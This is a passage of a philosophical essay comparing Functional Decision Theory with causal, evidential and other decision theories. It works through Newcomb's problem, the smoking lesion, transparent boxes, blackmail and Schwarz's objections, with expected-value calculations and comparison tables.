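This has the same structure as Spohn's graph with an early decision, except that the function's output replaces the decision and has no date. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting the output to "one box" is worth $990,000, and setting it to "both" is worth $11,000. A player who has followed this reasoning will be 99% sure that the million is there, but that gives her no reason to switch to taking both. To consider taking both, she has to suppose that the function outputs "both", and then the predictor would have found that answer too.

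In the smoker's gene case, no arrow runs from the function's output to cancer, because nothing that causes the cancer computes the agent's decision. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death $1,000,000, and the gene affects her choice by giving her a taste for smoking that she can't detect. If p is her probability of having the gene, smoking has a higher expected value by p × $1,000. They call this case "badly confused", because in a population that followed EDT no one would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

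*Functional Decision Theory* lists earlier work with similar ideas by Spohn (2012), Meacham (2010), Yudkowsky (2010), Wei Dai (2009), Gary Drescher (2006) and Gauthier (1994). It does not mention Horgan, Price, Fisher or Hurley. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his complaints was that the theory closely resembles Fisher's and the one in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and that the version he read mentioned neither.

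### When the player can see the million

The second difference between the formulas matters when both boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he predicts that the player will leave the $1,000 when she sees two full boxes. If she does see two full boxes, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both, as in Gibbard and Harper's version.

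Under FDT, she asks what would follow from each output her decision function could give for the input "both boxes are full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

She would surely take the $1,000 if the second box were empty, so q is 1, and the values are $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. She therefore leaves it, although she can see the million. Among 1,000 such players, about 990 find both boxes full, and the other ten find the second box empty and take the $1,000.

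Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she follows either and knows that she does, she can't honestly promise to pay, so he leaves her in the desert. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box.

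Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be because a death in the desert is more vivid, or because keeping the money would betray someone who saved your life. The second explanation weakens their comparison, because someone who pays out of gratitude or because she promised is acting on a reason that doesn't apply to the boxes. Her willingness to pay therefore doesn't show that she should leave the $1,000.

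### What each theory varies

| Theory | What the agent varies | Must it come before the forecast? | What ties it to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horgan, 1981 | Her act | No | The match between act and forecast, which she holds fixed |
| Price | Her act, as someone deciding on it | No | The probability of the forecast given the act, as it appears to someone deciding |
| Spohn | The decision that produces the act | Yes | The decision causes the forecast |
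| Fisher | Her disposition at the critical point | Yes | The disposition causes the forecast |
| Meacham, causal version | Her whole plan | Yes | The plan causes the forecast |
| Meacham, evidential version | Her whole plan | No | The plan is evidence about the forecast |
| Hurley | What the members of a group do together | No | A common aim, which an ordinary predictor lacks |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | No, since it has no date | The predictor computes the same function |

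FDT differs from CDT in two main respects. It considers what produces the act, and it allows a connection with the forecast that doesn't follow the order of time. The theories of Spohn and Fisher and the causal version of Meacham's have only the first feature, while those of Horgan and Price have only the second. Only the evidential version of Meacham's theory has both, but it connects the plan to the forecast by evidence alone. Hurley's group reasoning is a separate case. Like FDT, it evaluates several people's acts together, but an aim unites the group, whereas FDT connects people who reason alike even if they want different things for themselves.

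Price's tie also differs from FDT's because it depends on the standpoint of the person deciding. Gallow notes that Price wants to move causal decision theorists towards a subjectivist theory of causation. For Yudkowsky and Soares, whether a predictor computes the player's function is a fact about the predictor.

Poellinger comes close to FDT in a third way, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph. But he links the act directly to the forecast, while FDT links both to the decision function. This lets FDT avoid the objection that pushing the player's hand would change the forecast, since the push would change the act without changing the function.

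### Verdicts in five cases

The five cases are the standard problem, the smoker's gene, a prediction made before the player's birth, a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, and two transparent boxes that are both full. The copy lives so far away that neither player has ever influenced the other, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma, with $1,000,000 each if both cooperate. Hardly any of these authors discussed all five cases, so many of the entries are inferred from their rules.

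| Theory | Standard problem | Smoker's gene | Forecast before birth | Distant copy | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both | Smoke | Both | Defect | Both |
| EDT | One | Abstain | One | Cooperate | Both |
| Horgan, 1981 | One | Smoke, with an added restriction | One | Cooperate | Both |
| Price | One | Smoke | One | Cooperate | Open |
| Spohn | One, if she decided before the forecast | Smoke | Both | Defect | One, if she decided before the forecast |
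| Fisher | One | Smoke | Both | Defect | One |
| Meacham, causal version | One | Smoke | Both | Defect | One |
| Meacham, evidential version | One | Abstain, if the gene influences her plan | One | Cooperate | One |
| Hurley | Both, unless the predictor is a partner | Smoke | Both | Cooperate, if both reason as a group | Both, unless the predictor is a partner |
| FDT | One | Smoke | One | Cooperate | One |

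In the smoking lesion problem, Horgan and Price can both recommend smoking, but only by restricting which correlations count. Horgan can require that the correlation hold whatever reasoning leads to the act, and Price can require that it hold among people who act for the evidential reason. FDT also recommends smoking, by leaving an arrow out of the causal graph. EDT recommends abstaining only if the smoker can't detect the gene's influence on her.

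A forecast from before her birth makes no difference to Horgan or Price, since neither requires the act to come first. But Spohn shares Fisher's trouble with early forecasts. He requires the arrows in a graph to follow the order of time, so a decision can influence only what comes later. Suppose the predictor calculated her choice from the state of the universe a billion years ago. That state influenced both the forecast and, eventually, her decision. This is Eells's graph, in which Spohn recommends taking both boxes.

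Leaving the state of the universe out of the graph doesn't help her. Under Spohn's usual rule for a missing common cause, the graph would then have an arrow from the forecast to her decision. When she deletes the decision, that arrow runs from the forecast to her act instead, and she cuts it. The backward arrow that Spohn allows in other cases can't be used here either, because it stands for a decision that caused both the act and the forecast.

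Spohn's account also excludes some forecasts that Fisher's allows. Spohn needs the player to have decided before the forecast, so a forecast made yesterday is too early if she decides today. Fisher requires only that her dispositions could have been shaped before the forecast. Spohn can't use Tyler's reply, which moves the relevant moment back to whatever produced the player, because he needs a decision at that moment. The early universe had made no decision, even if one might say it was disposed to produce a one-boxer.

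With the distant copy, Horgan's player is certain that the two will act alike, whatever she expects to do herself, so she cooperates. Price's player also cooperates, because a copy that reasons as she does will cooperate for the same reason. Spohn's player defects, since neither prisoner's decision can influence the other's. Joint cooperation is still an equilibrium in his theory of games, but he needs to explain what connects the prisoners' decisions. The players in Fisher's theory and the causal version of Meacham's also defect, because a player's disposition or plan has no effect on the copy's.

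The answer changes if a machine scanned her this morning and built the copy on another planet. Her disposition then helped produce the copy's, so Fisher would recommend cooperating. Spohn would too if she had already made up her mind when the machine scanned her. Under FDT, the copy's history doesn't matter as long as the copy computes the same function.

A comment by Schwarz shows how a case of this kind could arise without a predictor. Three pilots fly a plane that follows a majority vote. They have the same data and reach the same conclusions unless cosmic rays have damaged one of them, which is unlikely but would make it safer to divert. A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, in which case at least one of them is damaged and he should vote to divert. CDT therefore seems to imply that every healthy pilot should vote to divert, although they would all rather fly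 on. Schwarz, who defends CDT, finds this perplexing.

When both boxes are transparent, Horgan's player takes both, because she can no longer suppose a past in which the second box was empty. Price thought it unclear whether a player in this position could believe the story and still regard herself as choosing. For Fisher and both versions of Meacham's theory, the best disposition or plan is the one that leads the predictor to fill the box. In the causal version of Meacham's theory, this holds only if the predictor acted during the player's lifetime. Spohn's entry extends his view of the toxin puzzle, that someone who has really decided to drink the toxin will drink it even though doing so no longer affects her reward.

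In these five cases, Price, Horgan and the evidential version of Meacham's theory come closest to FDT, although none of them uses decision functions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case in which Horgan, at least, differs from FDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who always tells the truth knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He writes that he has sent it because either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't.

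If she gets the letter and pays, she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying even if she knows her own mind perfectly. But paying doesn't prevent termites. If t is the chance of termites, people who would refuse lose t × $1,000,000 on average, and people who would pay lose the same plus (1 − t) × $1,000. FDT recommends refusing, because the output of her function influences whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. Spohn's and Fisher's theories and both versions of Meacham's also recommend refusing.

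Horgan's rule seems to tell the letter's recipient to pay. She is certain of the connection between paying and having no termites, and this certainty doesn't rest on evidence about what she will do. She also can't rule out either past. Price's view appears to give the same result if the predictor can foresee even random choices. He could object that she might inspect the house and then do the opposite of what the letter implies, but a player with a peephole could do the same with Newcomb's boxes.

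### What if the function gave a different answer?

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem is "one box", it could no more have been "both" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. So the agent has to suppose something impossible when she evaluates at least one of her options. Schwarz objects that nobody has explained what she should expect under that supposition, and raises three difficulties.

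Mathematicians make impossible suppositions, for example that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the same held for the supposition that FDT recommends both boxes, it would follow both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain the million.

The second difficulty is that, while making the supposition, she must presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. James Joyce proved a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that degrees of belief under a supposition obey the laws of probability.

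Schwarz also asks whether FDT would give different answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one. If so, it might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, but they regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that the agent doesn't need a general theory of such suppositions, only answers to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. Asking what would happen if she used a different function would not avoid the problem, because she would also have to imagine that everyone who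 predicts her present function predicts the new one instead.

The comparison with the twin prime conjecture is better than Schwarz's example of the largest prime might suggest, because an agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know which output is impossible, just as nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. But her uncertainty about the output doesn't settle what else to change. If she asked how probable the million is given each output, she would be reasoning as EDT does, only about outputs instead of acts, and would still need a reason to ignore some correlations. FDT's graph supplies that reason, and its formula takes the graph as given. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer a graph of causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no such method existed for the non-causal arrows in 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

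Suppose an ordinary predictor, such as a psychologist, forecasts the player's choice from a questionnaire. If he works out what she will decide, there is an arrow from her decision function to his forecast, and under FDT she should take one box. If her answers are only symptoms, like a taste for gum, there is no arrow, and she should take both. FDT's advice depends on this arrow, but the theory doesn't explain how to tell whether it exists. Leslie had the same trouble deciding when a rough model counts as a copy, and Price had it deciding which correlations count. Because FDT leaves this question open, a theory's closeness to FDT isn't evidence that the theory is right.

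Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem, which is at least possible. This would bring FDT close to Fisher's theory. But if she holds fixed everything her character doesn't influence, the distant copy and the forecast from before her birth stay the same, so she defects against the copy and takes both boxes. If she treats her character as evidence about other things, the smoker's gene becomes a problem again, as in the evidential version of Meacham's theory. FDT avoids both results by having her suppose something impossible.

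Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty, because if determinism is true, the agent can really perform only one act. In their view, a two-boxer who imagines taking one box changes the act while holding the output of her decision function fixed. Schwarz answers that she can imagine a situation in which her function does output "one box". Elga's bets show that such suppositions can cause problems in a deterministic world, but those problems concern the laws of nature or the past, which, unlike arithmetic, could have been different.

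Schwarz also argues that FDT is not just CDT with a different reading of counterfactuals. He agrees with Horgan that when the predictor is very reliable, "if you took one box, you would get a million" has a true reading. But FDT sometimes evaluates an act by imagining situations in which nobody performs it. In a blackmail case, FDT favors refusing because someone who would refuse probably never receives a demand, and so never gets to refuse.

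### Blackmail, parents and fair tests

Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Schwarz writes that you should obviously pay, whatever sort of person the blackmailer prefers to target, because "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table". A commenter, James, replied that functional decision theory does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes and the demand is small enough.

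Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that shows how small the chance of a mistaken demand must be for FDT to recommend refusing blackmail. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer always sends a demand to people who would pay, and with probability e he mistakenly sends one to someone who would refuse. Refusing therefore costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs whatever he demands. If he demands $1,000 and e is 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, so under FDT the victim refuses even after receiving the letter. If he demands one dollar, she should refuse only if e is below one in a million.

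Schwarz replied that such a reliable blackmailer is still possible. He is right, but the intuition that one should pay a dollar probably comes from thinking about ordinary blackmailers, whom FDT would also recommend paying. His objection is more persuasive with the $1,000 demand, where the victim loses a million by following a policy that has already failed to deter the blackmailer.

His other example is about parenthood. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 100, a life with them 10 and never existing 0, and let r be the probability that your father's choice came from the same function as yours. Your expected value is (1 − r) × 100 if FDT's answer is "no children" and 10 if it is "children".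 FDT therefore recommends having children when r is above 0.9. CDT recommends having none, since you already exist, and following it makes you happier.

One commenter objected that the example gives the two theories' followers different payoffs, so comparing their lives proves nothing. James argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it as yours does. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe that he did. The example may add little to the case of the transparent boxes, because your existence corresponds to the million you can already see. Someone who can accept leaving the $1,000 in that case has no obvious reason to object in this one.

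Both of Schwarz's examples bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, which is that FDT's followers end up better off. The two limit this claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma itself. Schwarz argues that the claim holds only if "depends" already has the sense FDT gives it. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and if it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payout also depends on what is already in the box.

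Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no formal definition of fairness. They point out that a game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. Such a game would always punish FDT agents and might spare others. They think this is unfair, but don't know a principled way to exclude it.

Schwarz would instead build a successful agent by having it follow CDT and giving it some concern for other people and enough pride to resist threats. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own does much better by staying silent if the other is silent too, and no worse if the other confesses. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like it practically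 never arise. James objected that this blurs the distinction between what an agent wants and how well she pursues it. The objection is fair if the question is which act is rational for someone who cares only about her own sentence, since Schwarz's twin also cares about her partner's.
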